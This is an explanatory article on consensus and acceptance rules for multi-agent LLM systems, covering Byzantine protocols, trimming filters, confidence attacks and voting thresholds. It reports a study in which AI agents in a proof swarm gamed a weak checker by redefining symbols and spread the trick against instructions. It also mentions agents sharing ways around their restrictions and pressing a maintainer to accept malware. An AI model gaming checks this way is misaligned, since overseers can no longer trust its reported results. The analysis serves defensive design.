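The second round of voting protects the entry if the primary fails. After step 2, server 1 has evidence that three servers back the request, but the others may not have it yet. If server 1 changed its copy at that point and the primary then crashed, the next primary might give entry 12 to a different request. After step 3, at least two honest servers hold the evidence from step 2. A new primary has to collect reports from three of the four servers before it starts, so at least one report will come from those honest servers.

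Now suppose the primary is the faulty server and the other three are honest. For entry 12, it sends the first customer's order to server 1 and the second customer's order to servers 2 and 3. The first order can't get more than two supporters. The second can get three and commit, in which case server 1 copies the entry later. If the primary sends each server a different version, or sends nothing, no version gets three supporters. The servers then time out, and server 1 takes over as primary. A faulty primary can delay agreement, but it can't make the honest servers commit different entries.

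### Code that runs the protocol and models that hold a discussion

AI agents can use consensus in two designs. In the first, ordinary code runs a protocol such as PBFT and carries the agents' proposals as data, so a strange proposal can't make the code miscount votes. *S-Bus* uses this design, but with a protocol for crash faults.

In the second design, the language models exchange messages, weigh each other's arguments and decide for themselves when they agree. The quorum proof then no longer applies, because it assumes that honest participants never vote for two proposals for the same entry. A program can ensure this by checking a stored record before each vote, but a model given the same rule may forget its earlier vote, misread the tally, or change its mind after reading a persuasive message. Such an agent isn't honest in the proof's sense, even though it isn't malicious.

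The classical guarantees therefore apply only to the first design, which is the better choice for settling the order of entries in a ledger. The second design is useful for questions that require deliberation, because models often improve their answers by reading each other's reasoning. However, researchers have to measure how reliably the models then agree.

### Asking models to agree on a number

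In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer measured agreement with a very simple task. Each agent starts with a random whole number from 0 to 50. In every round, it sends all the others a number and a short justification, and then votes to stop or continue. A run ends when two-thirds of the agents vote to stop, or after 50 rounds. It counts as *valid consensus* if all the honest agents end with the same number and one of them started with it.

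They first ran 600 games without any adversary, using two sizes of the open model Qwen3.

| Games without adversaries | Valid consensus |
|---|---|
| All 600 | 41.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 15.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.4% |
| Groups of 4 | 46.6% |
| Groups of 16 | 33.3% |
| Qwen3-14B, prompt warns of possible adversaries | 59.1% |
| Qwen3-14B, prompt doesn't mention adversaries | 75.4% |

Qwen3-14B scored 16 percentage points lower and took roughly twice as long to converge when it was warned about faulty agents, even though no agents were faulty. Telling agents to be suspicious in order to make them safer may therefore make it harder for them to agree.

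Most of the failures were timeouts, which are better for a shared record than invalid results because they leave it unchanged. The same pattern held when Berdoz and colleagues added one to four adversaries to eight honest Qwen3-14B agents. Even one adversary sharply reduced the success rate, but the group seldom stopped on an invalid result. These adversaries were weaker than Byzantine ones because they had to send everyone the same message, so they couldn't attempt the double voting that PBFT's quorums guard against.

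When there are no adversaries, a few lines of code would solve the game in one round, for instance by having every agent adopt the lowest number it received. The prompt included no such rule. Its instruction was to look for the number that most agents were proposing, which helps little when everyone starts with a different one. So the experiment mainly tests whether models can improvise a protocol, and they might do much better if given one.

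Berdoz and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one adversarial strategy and two models from one family. Both models are small, and the gap between them is so wide that we can infer little about frontier models from the percentages. Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the game with a frontier model, and the closest follow-up used an even smaller model.

### Trimming extreme values

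In that follow-up, *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, Anand and Pappas gave 15 honest Llama-3.2-3B agents a similar task and added adversaries, some pushing the numbers up and others down. They then added a filter, written in ordinary code, that sorts the other agents' numbers and removes the *f* highest and the *f* lowest before each model reads them. The filter belongs to a family called MSR (mean-subsequence-reduced), which dates from the 1980s.

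Suppose five honest agents propose 20, 22, 23, 24 and 26, and an adversary proposes 49. With *f* = 1, the filter removes the lowest and highest numbers, 20 and 49. A proposal of 25 would survive, but it would gain the adversary little. If an adversary's number survives, the *f* numbers removed above it can't all have come from adversaries, because there are at most *f* − 1 others. At least one honest number is therefore as high or higher, and by the same argument at least one is as low or lower. This means the surviving numbers always stay within the range of the honest ones.

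The filter raised agreement to about 100%. In one set of ten trials per setting, unfiltered agents agreed in 10% of trials with two adversaries and 30% with four, while filtered agents agreed in every trial. The operator doesn't need to know the exact number of adversaries. With *f* fixed at 6, filtered agents agreed in every trial with zero, two or four adversaries, while unfiltered agents agreed in 60%, 30% and 20% of trials, respectively.

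The filter helped even when there was no adversary to remove, probably because trimming six numbers from each end leaves only two or three from the middle, and these are nearly the same for every agent. The code therefore produces most of the agreement before any model reads a message.

Agreement also held when there were more adversaries than the 3*f* + 1 bound allows. Anand and Pappas explain that their adversaries proposed extreme values, which the filter removes, and didn't know that the filter existed. A subtler adversary could stay inside the honest range and keep the group from settling. When the bound is exceeded, every algorithm can be defeated by some strategy, but Anand and Pappas didn't search for one in this experiment.

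Trimming works for values that can be sorted from lowest to highest, such as stock counts, prices or delivery dates, but not for five plans to reorganise the warehouse. To filter text proposals, the agents first need to score each one, and the result then depends heavily on who assigns the scores.

### Whose confidence counts

One option is to let each agent rate its own answer. *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for this called CP-WBFT. Each agent reports an answer and a confidence between 0 and 1, then switches to the answer of any neighbour with higher confidence. The system then picks the answer with the highest average confidence, and counts supporters only to break a tie.

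They measure confidence either by asking the model for a number or by training a small classifier on the model's internal activations to predict whether its answer is right. The second method requires access to the model's weights.

With seven agents, six of them labelled Byzantine, the classifier version raised average accuracy from 14% to 100% when every agent could communicate with every other. Asking for a number worked less well, leading the group to the right answer on 90% of maths questions but only 30% of safety questions.

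The six were weaker models, such as GPT-3.5-turbo, answering as well as they could. If they had been Byzantine in the usual sense, tolerating them would have far exceeded the classical limit of one-third. Zheng and colleagues used only ten questions per task, chosen because strong models tend to get them right and weak ones don't. The experiment shows that confidence can pick out one strong model among six weak ones, but it doesn't test what happens when an agent lies about its confidence.

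Under this rule, lying should be devastating. If four warehouse agents propose adding 15 pumps with confidence 0.95, and a fifth proposes 51 with confidence 1, the four will switch to 51. Lee, Yun and colleagues tested such an attack in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, with adversaries that sent a weak model's answers and always claimed a confidence of 1. They compared CP-WBFT with their own method, Self-Anchored Consensus (SAC), in which the receiver does the scoring:

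1. Each agent answers the question and scores its own answer.
2. It reads its neighbours' answers and scores them with its own model, ignoring any confidence they claim.
3. It discards up to *F* of the lowest-scoring answers, but only those that score below its own.
4. It writes a new answer based on its old one and those that remain, and the process repeats, for six rounds in the experiments.

SAC adapts *W-MSR*, a version of trimming for networks in which agents hear only from their neighbours. Discarding messages can split such a network into groups that settle on different answers. To prevent this, the network must be *(F + 1)-robust*, meaning that for any two groups of agents with no members in common, at least one group has a member with *F* + 1 or more neighbours outside that group.

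The table shows the average accuracy of the strong honest agents in groups of seven, where every agent could receive messages from all the others. The first two tests had one adversary and two weak honest agents, and the third had three adversaries and no weak agents.

| Maths test and strong model | Before discussion | After CP-WBFT | After SAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, Qwen3-4B | 68% | 47% | 72% |
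| AIME 2025, Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 74–78% | 0% | 67% |
| HMMT-25, GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 10% | 93% |

CP-WBFT's failure with GPT-5.6 Sol shows that a capable model doesn't make up for a bad consensus rule. The classifier version might hold up better if one operator ran all the models and read their activations directly, because an agent on someone else's machine can report any confidence score.

SAC is clearly the better method, but in the last row it did worse than an immediate majority vote would have. All four GPT-5.6 Sol agents had every problem right before the discussion began, so a vote among the seven agents at that point would have scored 100%. Six rounds of scoring and rewriting lowered that to 93%. SAC needs *n*(1 + 2*T*) model calls for *n* agents and *T* rounds, which came to 91 calls per problem. Discussion did help the weak agents, whose accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 42% to 55%.

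The filter is also limited by the accuracy of the model doing the scoring. Lee and colleagues note that an agent that is confident in a mistake may give correct answers low scores and discard them. The adversarial agents in their tests didn't try to exploit this, for example by writing wrong answers designed to score well.

### Combining scores without a leader

PBFT can tolerate a bad primary, or leader, because replacing it takes little time. If every attempt involves a language model that takes minutes to answer, several bad leaders in a row cause a long delay. The other agents also vote only on whether to accept the leader's proposal, so it may pass even though another agent had a better one. Jo and Park (2025) therefore do without a leader in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents*.

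In DecentLLMs, several worker agents answer the same question independently. A separate group of evaluator agents scores each answer from 0 to 20 on five criteria, such as factual accuracy and logical consistency. The evaluators then broadcast their scores through a conventional protocol that prevents a dishonest evaluator from sending different scores to different evaluators. Each honest evaluator uses ordinary code, not a model, to combine the same scores with the same formula, so they all arrive at the same winner.

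The formula is the *geometric median*, the point with the smallest total distance to all the evaluators' scores. With a single score per answer, it is the ordinary median. Suppose three honest evaluators and two dishonest ones score two answers out of 100:

| Answer | Honest scores | Dishonest scores | Average | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 80, 84, 88 | 0, 0 | 50.4 | 80 |
| Bad | 30, 34, 38 | 100, 100 | 60.4 | 38 |

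Choosing by average score selects the bad answer, while choosing by median selects the good one, because extreme scores shift an average in proportion to how extreme they are, but a median depends mostly on how many evaluators are on each side.

DecentLLMs assumes an honest majority in both groups, signed messages and a network with known maximum delays. It answered 71 of 100 questions correctly on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. Jo and Park estimate that a leader-based system would get 64 right if it required a two-thirds vote and 50 if it required a majority, but they didn't run those systems. They assumed that the leader always had the lowest-ranked answer that could still win the vote, which would be the fifth best of nine under majority rule. Real leaders would often do better, so the assumption accounts for part of the gap. The comparison of delays also assumes the worst case,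 in which all the Byzantine leaders come first. DecentLLMs took about 221 seconds however many agents were Byzantine, while the leader-based designs took longer with each additional one.

In another test, Jo and Park kept eight honest evaluators and added dishonest ones, which gave the dishonest worker's answer full marks and everyone else's zero. The right answer still won with up to six dishonest evaluators. With seven, the dishonest answer won, although honest evaluators were still in the majority. This matches the paper's limit, which requires slightly more than a bare majority of honest evaluators. Honest evaluators also disagreed widely, giving one correct answer anything from 19 to 100, whereas the dishonest ones all gave the same scores. The dishonest workers were easy to catch because they inserted advertisements and altered numbers at random, and a plausible wrong answer would be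 harder to detect. In the run that Jo and Park show in detail, one honest worker's wrong answer scored 83.0 and another's correct answer scored only 55.6.

Jo and Park argue for DecentLLMs using known properties of the geometric median and these experiments. They prove no new theorem about it.

### Stopping once enough agents agree

The methods so far guard against bad answers, while Aegean, a protocol by Ruan and colleagues, is mainly meant to avoid waiting for slow ones. On AIME problems, the fastest of three models took 5.8 seconds per round on average and the slowest took 370.6. Removing one model wouldn't solve this, because the slowest model changes from round to round.

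In Aegean, a leader collects answers from a quorum of agents, sends the set back to everyone for another attempt, and repeats. It stops when the same answer has had the support of at least *α* agents for *β* rounds in a row. The system then cancels any model still running. If three agents answer 17, 17 and 13 in one round and 13, 17 and 13 in the next, a system with *α* = 2 and *β* = 1 would have stopped at 17 after the first round. With *β* = 2, the count restarts when the majority changes to 13, and the system chooses 13 if it keeps its majority for another round.

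Raising either setting improves accuracy only up to a point. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, accuracy was 85% with *β* = 1 and about 98% with *β* = 2, and more rounds did not improve it further. On olympiad problems, five models got almost nothing right with *α* = 1 and about 43% right with *α* = 3. Stricter thresholds only made them slower. With *α* = 1 the system takes whichever answer comes first, and the fastest model is presumably rarely the best on hard problems.

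Aegean was 1.2 to 20 times as fast as a system that waits for every agent and runs for a preset maximum number of rounds, and its accuracy was at most 2.5 percentage points lower. The 20-fold speedup occurred on a heavily loaded server where the other system's requests had piled up. The speedup with commercial models accessed over the internet, 2.7 to 6.2 times, is probably a better guide to ordinary use.

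Aegean's speed depends on assuming that agents fail only by going silent. It can work with quorums of *f* + 1 out of 2*f* + 1 agents. Two such quorums may share only one member, which is too few if that member is Byzantine. PBFT's client waits for two matching replies in a group of four, but Aegean's client receives the final answer only from the leader, so a dishonest leader could return any answer. That risk may be acceptable for answering questions in a company that runs all its own agents, but it is harder to accept when the answer is a change to a record that other agents will act on.

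## Automatic acceptance rules and how agents game them

Many proposals don't need a vote because ordinary code can test them, as LogAct's rule-based voter does. These checks use little compute, always give the same answer for the same input, and argument can't change their results. But they cover only what someone thought to write down, so an agent can satisfy a rule without fulfilling the rule's purpose.

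### What a pass establishes

| Check | What a pass establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Format and type rules | The proposal has the right fields, with the right kind of value in each | Whether the values are true |
| Invariant (a condition that the shared state must always meet) | The change won't break the condition | Anything the condition doesn't mention |
| Test suite | The code gave the expected results in the tested cases | All other cases, and whether the expected results were right |
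| Formal proof | The statement follows from its definitions and axioms in every case | Whether it is the statement that people wanted proved |
| Signed tool output | The holder of a certain key produced the output, and nobody has altered it since | Whether the output is correct, current and relevant |

The warehouse record could have two invariants: stock never falls below zero, and recorded stock equals opening stock plus everything received minus everything removed. If the record meets both at the start, and the system refuses every change that would break either, the record will always meet them. The system still accepts the misprinted delivery note, because 40 + 51 = 91 satisfies both.

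An invariant based on a second document would catch the misprint. Suppose the total received against a purchase order can't exceed the quantity ordered. If the order was for 15 pumps, the system rejects "add 51 pumps". A limit of 20 pumps per proposal would also block that proposal, but an agent could reach the same total by submitting three proposals for 17. The purchase order rule prevents this, unless the agent can also edit the purchase order. However, the rule rejects correct proposals when a supplier sends more than the warehouse ordered.

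Tests have similar gaps. An agent that can see the tests can write code that handles only those cases, and one that can edit the tests can delete any it fails. Even without gaming, 100 randomly chosen tests have about a 37% chance of missing a bug that affects 1% of inputs.

Signatures help when an agent might invent or alter a tool's output. If the scanner at the goods entrance signs its count of 15 pumps, an agent can't change that to 51. But it could attach the same signed count to two proposals and add 30 pumps, so the signed data should include a delivery number that the system accepts only once. A signature wouldn't have helped with the misprint, since the supplier would have signed the wrong figure.

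Like LogAct's voters, these checks need protection from the proposals they judge. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026) describes a project in which AI agents translated a proof from quantum complexity theory into code. The agents that reviewed changes took their instructions from the accepted version of the repository, so a proposal could not change the instructions used to review it.

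### What a proof checker leaves to people

Formal proof is the strictest check in the table. In Lean, a programming language for mathematics, an author writes a statement and its proof as code, and a small program called the kernel checks every step so that readers don't have to. Gloeckle, Rammal and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Automatic Textbook Formalization* that people then need to trust only the kernel and a few dozen lines of definitions and final statements per publication.

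Those few dozen lines determine what the proof means, and the kernel can't check whether they are right. *Trustworthy Numerical Software in the Age of AI* (2026) notes that Formal Conjectures, a collection of mathematical problems written in Lean, carries a warning that its statements may not capture the original conjectures.

A file can also compile without containing a complete proof. Lean lets authors write "sorry" in place of a proof or add new axioms, which Lean accepts without proof. *A Lean Formalization of Hamilton's Three-Manifold Theorem* (2026) therefore requires a fresh build without warnings or relevant placeholders, and a report that the final theorem depends on exactly three standard axioms. It doesn't treat a successful build as evidence that the theorem has the intended meaning.

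These checks let a project accept work from strangers. *Choir* (Qi, 2026) describes an open protocol in which anyone's agents can contribute proofs. Code rebuilds each contribution from source and confirms that the published statement hasn't changed before a coordinator reviews and merges it.

### The DeepMind swarm

*A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms* (Paglieri and five colleagues at Google DeepMind, September 2026) describes 100 agents running Gemini 3.1 Pro that worked together on 71 problems from Formal Conjectures, ranging from easy exercises to unsolved conjectures. tbreak, a technology site, reports that the agents shared model weights and core instructions and differed only in a randomly assigned mathematical persona.

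The agents could post on a public board, send each other private messages and read a shared library. When a checker passed a proof, the system automatically added the file to the library and locked the problem, so no other agent could get credit for it. The instructions required genuine proofs and warned that the system would detect and reject any attempt to bypass verification.

The checker was much weaker than that warning suggested. It searched for a few forbidden keywords, confirmed that the text outside the editable part of the file hadn't changed, and compiled the file. Kumari (2026), in *Can AI agents police each other?*, notes that the checker didn't fully check whether a proof established the intended statement.

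The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* reports that the run began at 11:18 and that the agents had genuinely solved 37 problems by 12:15. An agent named prover-theta then ran into a bug that made the checker misread one of its answers. While working around the bug, it found that code in the editable part of the file could change the meaning of the theorem's symbols. The theorem's text stayed the same, but Lean was now checking a trivial statement, which the agent could easily prove. Prover-theta saved the method in its notes for future runs.

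Other agents were reading the library to learn proof techniques, and some worked out the trick from the accepted files and copied it into their notes. The trick also spread by private message. Within about 27 minutes, the checker had accepted false solutions to all 34 remaining problems. The agents were getting through problems about twice as fast as before, even though these included unsolved conjectures, so a simple alarm on the acceptance rate might have caught this.

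Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, quotes the paper's breakdown of how the agents behaved, and the press reports give the same counts:

| Group | Agents | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiters | 9 | Ignored the instructions and used the trick |
| Converts | 5 | Held back at first, then used it |
| Whistleblowers | 24 | Refused to use it, and warned others or complained |
| Unaware | 62 | Kept working on real proofs and never noticed |

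The headline figure of 14% understates how tempting the trick was, because only 38 agents knew about it. Of those, 14 (37%) used it.

Notes from the agents that switched to cheating show how the system's design influenced them. One saw other agents' false proofs accepted and concluded that the threat of rejection "now appears to be a bluff." Others had spent a long time on honest proofs when a cheating agent claimed the problem first. Because each claim locked the problem permanently, agents that followed the instructions lost out to those that cheated.

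Some whistleblowers investigated thoroughly. Prover-beta lost a hard problem, examined the library, and told three other agents that the proofs there were fake. It also filed bug reports and stopped working until somebody restored the system's integrity. Prover-rho reproduced the flaw in a private test but didn't submit a false proof. It posted a public warning, filed a report and left the simulation. Other agents asked the organisers to take credit away from the cheaters and reopen the problems.

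None of this reversed any acceptances. The agents couldn't remove a file, dispute a solution, reopen a problem or penalise another agent, and nobody read their complaints until the run ended. The boycott may even have helped the cheaters slightly by leaving them fewer competitors.

A case study like this can show that a behavior is possible, but not how common it is. According to tbreak, the same split between cheaters, converts and whistleblowers appeared in independent runs, so it probably wasn't due to chance. But every agent used the same model, faced the same weak checker and competed for credit in the same way. The counts could be very different if any of these changed.

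Incidents outside the experiment provide some evidence that agents share shortcuts. Clark describes an earlier one in which agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's made about 18,000 posts on a German wiki, exchanging answers to a web-search task and ways around their restrictions. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* discusses a case in which Anthropic agents coordinated while pressing the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malware. Neither was a controlled experiment, so they don't help much in estimating how often agents share shortcuts.

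### How one false acceptance spreads

Agents use committed entries as inputs to later proposals, which is much of the benefit of sharing a record. The public project unsorry, in which agents complete unfinished Lean proofs, advertises that each accepted result makes the next one easier. But agents can reuse an accepted error just as easily.

Sometimes later entries rely on false content. If the warehouse record shows 91 pumps when only 55 are on the shelves, another agent may accept an order for 80. The risk grows with the number of entries a proposal relies on. If 1% of committed entries are bad, independently of each other, a proposal that relies on 50 of them has about a 39% chance of including at least one bad entry among them.

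In the DeepMind swarm, the damage came from agents copying the method used to produce false solutions. These solutions were valid proofs of trivial statements, so an agent that built on one wouldn't have derived anything false from it. But every accepted file was also an example of what the checker would accept, and it was more persuasive than the written instructions because it had already passed.

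*Mind Viruses* (2026), a study of ideas that spread between agents, points out that a shared memory that stores text word for word does the copying itself, so no agent has to be persuaded to pass the text on. DeepMind's library worked this way, and an accepted file was immediately available to all 100 agents. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) adds that shared infrastructure can carry bad content between agents with no direct relationship.

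Agents are also more likely to do something harmful when it continues work already in progress. In *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 20 scenarios in four set-ups. The agents took prohibited actions in 0–5% of normal tasks, but in 40–95% of cases where they inherited unfinished work already heading towards one. A modified model wrote the unsafe work for the experiment, and the test covered only one handover, so it doesn't show that the behaviour would keep spreading by itself.

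In a simple model of this kind of error, each bad entry leads to *b* more bad entries per hour, and the system removes a fraction *r* of the existing ones per hour. The number of bad entries grows if *b* is greater than *r*. In the DeepMind swarm, *r* was zero because nobody could remove anything, so the growth stopped only when the problems ran out. Better checks, quarantine and sanctions would reduce *b*, while appeals and records of where each entry came from would increase *r*.

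### Checking the meaning

Several agents in the swarm, including some that had cheated, proposed fixes for the checker. One fix was to inspect the code for redefined symbols. Another was to compare, in an isolated environment, the theorem Lean had actually checked with the intended one.

Comparing the proved theorem with the intended one is the better fix, because nobody has to predict every trick. The system already has the correct statement, so it can reject any proof of a different one. *A Lean Formalization of Hamilton's Three-Manifold Theorem* includes such a check, which inspects each statement after Lean has expanded all the notation. But the project used this check in ordinary work, not against agents competing to get past it.

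Paglieri and colleagues don't think patching the checker is enough. The Next Web reports that they expect agents to keep finding new ways to cheat after each patch, with the advantage of speed and persistence. That seems too pessimistic for the proofs in their experiment, where the correct statement was known in advance. It is more convincing for software or stock records, because nobody can fully specify what "correct" means.

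When agents write the statements as well as the proofs, there is no trusted version to compare the statements with, so somebody has to read them. Gloeckle and colleagues had about 30,000 Claude agents translate a 500-page textbook into Lean. Each change had to build successfully and get approval from two reviewer agents, one that compared the statements with the book and one that checked code quality. The project took a week and cost about $100,000, or $300 for each of the main theorems and definitions. Some changes waited so long in the single merge queue that they no longer fitted the current version, and the agents had to rework them.

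Model reviewers catch real problems. In *Vertex Operator Algebras in Lean* (2026), several AI models reviewed every headline result, and the project corrected or narrowed statements that claimed too much. But a reviewer's approval has all the weaknesses of any other vote, including the possibility that reviewers approve each other's work. Palomar, a registry of Lean proofs, uses an AI review to compare formal statements with informal ones, and its policy states that this isn't expert review.

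In *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026), auditor agents fix simple mistakes and pass difficult cases to a human expert, which keeps people involved without making them read everything. Only the expert can mark a theorem as verified after it has failed the automatic check, for instance because the source contains a misprint. This is a sensible way to handle false rejections, as long as there are few enough for a person to examine.

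### Quarantine before publication

DeepMind's system published each proof as soon as the checker accepted it. A *quarantine* instead keeps accepted work out of the shared state until it passes a further check. In *Hypothesis-Disciplined Multi-Agent Automated Formalization of Asymptotic Statistical Theory* (2026), agents write proofs in isolated copies of a repository and a reviewer examines them. At set checkpoints, another agent adds the accepted proofs to the main version and rebuilds everything from scratch.

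Quarantine causes delays, which add up when results depend on each other. With a one-hour quarantine, a chain of ten results takes at least nine hours longer, because each result has to wait for the one before it. Tau Ceti, a Lean library built by agents, uses a milder form of quarantine. It publishes definitions written by AI but labels them untrusted at first. Confidence in them grows through hostile review and as agents build later results on them. This is faster, but it works only if agents pay attention to the label.

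A delay alone wouldn't have been enough in the DeepMind swarm. Prover-theta could have kept submitting false proofs, and the same weak checker would have accepted them an hour later. The quarantine would have needed a stronger check, and the system would have had to postpone the lock and the credit. Auditors would also have needed access to the files during the quarantine, because prover-beta discovered the fraud by reading the library.

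### Withdrawing what depends on a bad entry

A system that finds a bad entry also has to find everything that relied on it. This requires *provenance*, a record of where each entry came from and what it used. Lean supplies much of this automatically. If someone removes a lemma and rebuilds the library, every proof that used the lemma stops compiling. Missing proofs are visible too. *A software infrastructure proposal for mathematical research with AI agents* (2026) uses a hand-prepared example to demonstrate a library page that shows which results are proved and which still depend on a placeholder.

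In the warehouse, each proposal would have to list the entries it relied on. The order for 80 pumps would list the entry for the delivery of 51, and correcting that entry would flag the order for another check.

This kind of provenance wouldn't have traced the cheating in the DeepMind swarm, because an agent that reads a file and copies its method leaves no formal dependency. Fixing the checker and rerunning it on all 71 solutions would have been easier.

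Agents can also recheck an entire project. The maintainers in *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* had agents compare their formal statements with the original paper, record every discrepancy and repair them, repeating this until an audit found nothing new. This removes the errors the auditors can recognise, but it can take a lot of computation.

### Appeals and sanctions

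Nobody was reading the whistleblowers' reports, which made them less useful. Even if someone had been, they would have had less than half an hour to notice the reports, understand the flaw and stop the run.

Code could have handled part of this. Prover-rho had a test file that demonstrated the flaw, and a system could run such a file automatically and pause publication if the demonstration succeeded. *A Lean Formalization of Hamilton's Three-Manifold Theorem* similarly requires the coordinating agent to rerun claimed counterexamples before accepting them. Requiring a working demonstration would also make it harder for agents to block competitors with false complaints. Reports should probably be private at first, because prover-rho's public warning named the technique it complained about.

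Paglieri and colleagues propose broader reforms based on the work of Elinor Ostrom, a political economist who studied how communities manage shared resources such as fisheries and pastures. The Indian Express quotes them recommending *graduated sanctions* (penalties that increase with repeated violations) and *collective-choice rules* (which let participants help set their own rules). They also recommend communication channels that people can audit and monitor. The swarm already had a public board and a library that agents could audit, though nobody monitored its feedback channel during the run. It had no sanctions and no way for agents to set the rules, so those two ideas remain untested.

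Sanctions might have deterred the converts, at least one of which began cheating after seeing that nobody enforced the rules. They might have had less effect on the nine exploiters, which ignored the instructions from the start. It is also unclear whether a penalty would deter a program that an operator can restart from the same weights. Suspending an agent's right to submit proposals would limit the damage even if it didn't change the agent's behaviour.

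Somebody also has to decide who deserves a penalty. The whistleblowers outnumbered the cheaters 24 to 14, but a majority vote would have depended on the 62 agents that didn't know anything was wrong. In a swarm with more cheaters, the cheaters could use the same power against honest agents.

Paglieri and colleagues call the outcome "a failure of institutional design, not of normative capacity". The whistleblowers are good evidence that the institutional design failed. It is harder to accept that normative capacity did not fail, since more than a third of the agents that knew about the trick used it against explicit instructions.

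They also argue that depriving agents of legitimate channels only encourages them to build hidden ones. The German wiki makes this plausible, but they had no comparison group without a shared library. Without one, prover-theta would presumably still have found the flaw, since it did so alone, but most of the other cheaters might never have learned of it.

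## Choosing a voting rule and an approval threshold

When code can't test whether a proposal is right, validators have to judge it, and the operator has to decide how many approvals to require. Raising the threshold keeps more bad proposals out of the record but also rejects more good ones. If the operator knows roughly how often validators err and how harmful each kind of error is, they can calculate the best threshold with simple arithmetic.

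### Condorcet's jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, published the classic argument for majority voting in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) states his theorem for a group that chooses between two options, one of which is correct. It has two conditions:

- *Competence.* Every voter has the same probability of being right, and that probability is above one-half.
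- *Independence.* Whether one voter is right doesn't change the probability that another is right.

Under these conditions, a majority vote is more likely to be right as the group grows (counting only odd sizes, to avoid ties), and the probability approaches 1. If each voter is right 60% of the time, a majority vote among five voters is right 68% of the time, among 25 about 85%, and among 101 about 98%. If each voter is right only 40% of the time, larger groups do worse, and a majority vote among 25 is right about 15% of the time.

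Competence and independence are hard to satisfy together. Secret ballots stop votes from influencing each other, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that voters who share evidence can still make the same mistake. The warehouse validators are competent across all delivery notes, but their errors aren't independent because a misprint misleads all of them at once. If we consider only the misprinted notes, their votes might be independent, but each vote is almost certainly wrong. Independence is still the simplest assumption for comparing thresholds, though validators whose errors coincide will do worse than it predicts.

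A validator can also be right more than half the time overall and still approve most bad proposals. Suppose 80% of proposals are good and a validator approves 90% of all proposals, regardless of quality. It is right 74% of the time, but a majority of five such validators would approve 99% of bad proposals. A stricter version of the theorem therefore requires voters to be right more than half the time on good proposals and on bad ones separately.

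### Weighing the two kinds of error

Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, keep the two error rates apart. Their model describes organisations that accept or reject investment projects. Each of *n* members approves a good project with probability *p*(good) and a bad one with a lower probability, *p*(bad). The committee accepts a project if at least *k* members approve. If the members err independently, the probability of acceptance is

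*A*(*k*, *p*) = Σ C(*n*, *j*) *p*ʲ (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed from *j* = *k* to *n*,

where C(*n*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* members out of *n*, and *p* is *p*(good) or *p*(bad), depending on the project.

Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, apply this model to AI validators. They measure a threshold by its expected loss:

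loss = false rejection rate + κ × false acceptance rate

The false rejection rate is a share of the good proposals only, and the false acceptance rate a share of the bad ones. The weight κ (kappa) combines how common bad proposals are with how much damage they do:

κ = (share of bad proposals × cost of a false acceptance) ÷ (share of good proposals × cost of a false rejection)

Suppose one warehouse proposal in five is bad, and committing a bad one is four times as harmful as rejecting a good one. Then κ is (0.2 × 4) ÷ (0.8 × 1), or 1. If committing a bad one is 16 times as harmful, κ is 4. If only one proposal in twenty is bad, committing a bad one has to be 76 times as harmful before κ reaches 4, so a harmful mistake doesn't always justify a strict threshold.

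### A panel of five validators

Suppose five independent validators, none of which wrote the proposal, each approve good proposals with probability 0.8 and bad ones with probability 0.25. Each threshold then gives the following results.

| Approvals required | Good proposals accepted | Bad proposals accepted | Loss at κ = 1 | Loss at κ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.97% | 76.3% | 0.76 | 3.05 |
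| 2 | 99.3% | 36.7% | 0.37 | 1.48 |
| 3 | 94.2% | 10.4% | 0.16 | 0.47 |
| 4 | 73.7% | 1.6% | 0.28 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 32.8% | 0.1% | 0.67 | 0.68 |

A threshold of 3 is best at κ = 1, and a threshold of 4 is best at κ = 4. Raising the threshold from 3 to 4 lowers the approval rate by 20.5 percentage points for good proposals and 8.8 points for bad ones. The two thresholds are equally good when κ is 20.5 ÷ 8.8, or about 2.3.

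The same number measures how much evidence three approvals provide. A good proposal is about 2.3 times as likely as a bad one to get exactly three approvals out of five. If κ is above 2.3, three approvals are too weak to justify a commit. Replacing a rejection with an approval multiplies the ratio by 12, so four approvals give a ratio of about 28. A threshold of 4 is best for any κ between 2.3 and 28, so the operator needs only a rough idea of the costs. Unanimity makes sense only if κ is above 28.

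This example fits Sah and Stiglitz's general results. They prove that a simple majority is best when κ is 1 and the two individual error rates are equal, and that a committee should require more approvals when more of the proposals are bad. They also find that the best threshold rises more slowly than the size of the committee. If the error rates are equal, it rises by about one approval for every two members added. Adding four more validators like these, for a total of nine, raises the best threshold by two, to 5 at κ = 1 and 6 at κ = 4. At κ = 1, the loss falls from 0.16 to 0.07.

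Small details of the acceptance rule can change these figures a lot. The original warehouse rule required three approvals out of five but counted the proposer's own vote, which is always an approval, so a proposal needed only two approvals from the other four agents. With the same error rates, that rule accepts 26% of bad proposals instead of 10%. Either the proposer shouldn't vote, or the threshold should be one higher.

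Allowing resubmission also makes a threshold less strict. If an agent can submit the same proposal up to three times, and the validators judge it afresh each time, a threshold of 3 lets through 28% of bad proposals. With the same three attempts, a threshold of 4 accepts 98% of good proposals and 4.6% of bad ones, so it accepts more good proposals and fewer bad ones than a single vote at threshold 3. But validators will probably repeat their earlier votes when they see the same proposal again, so the benefit would be smaller in practice.

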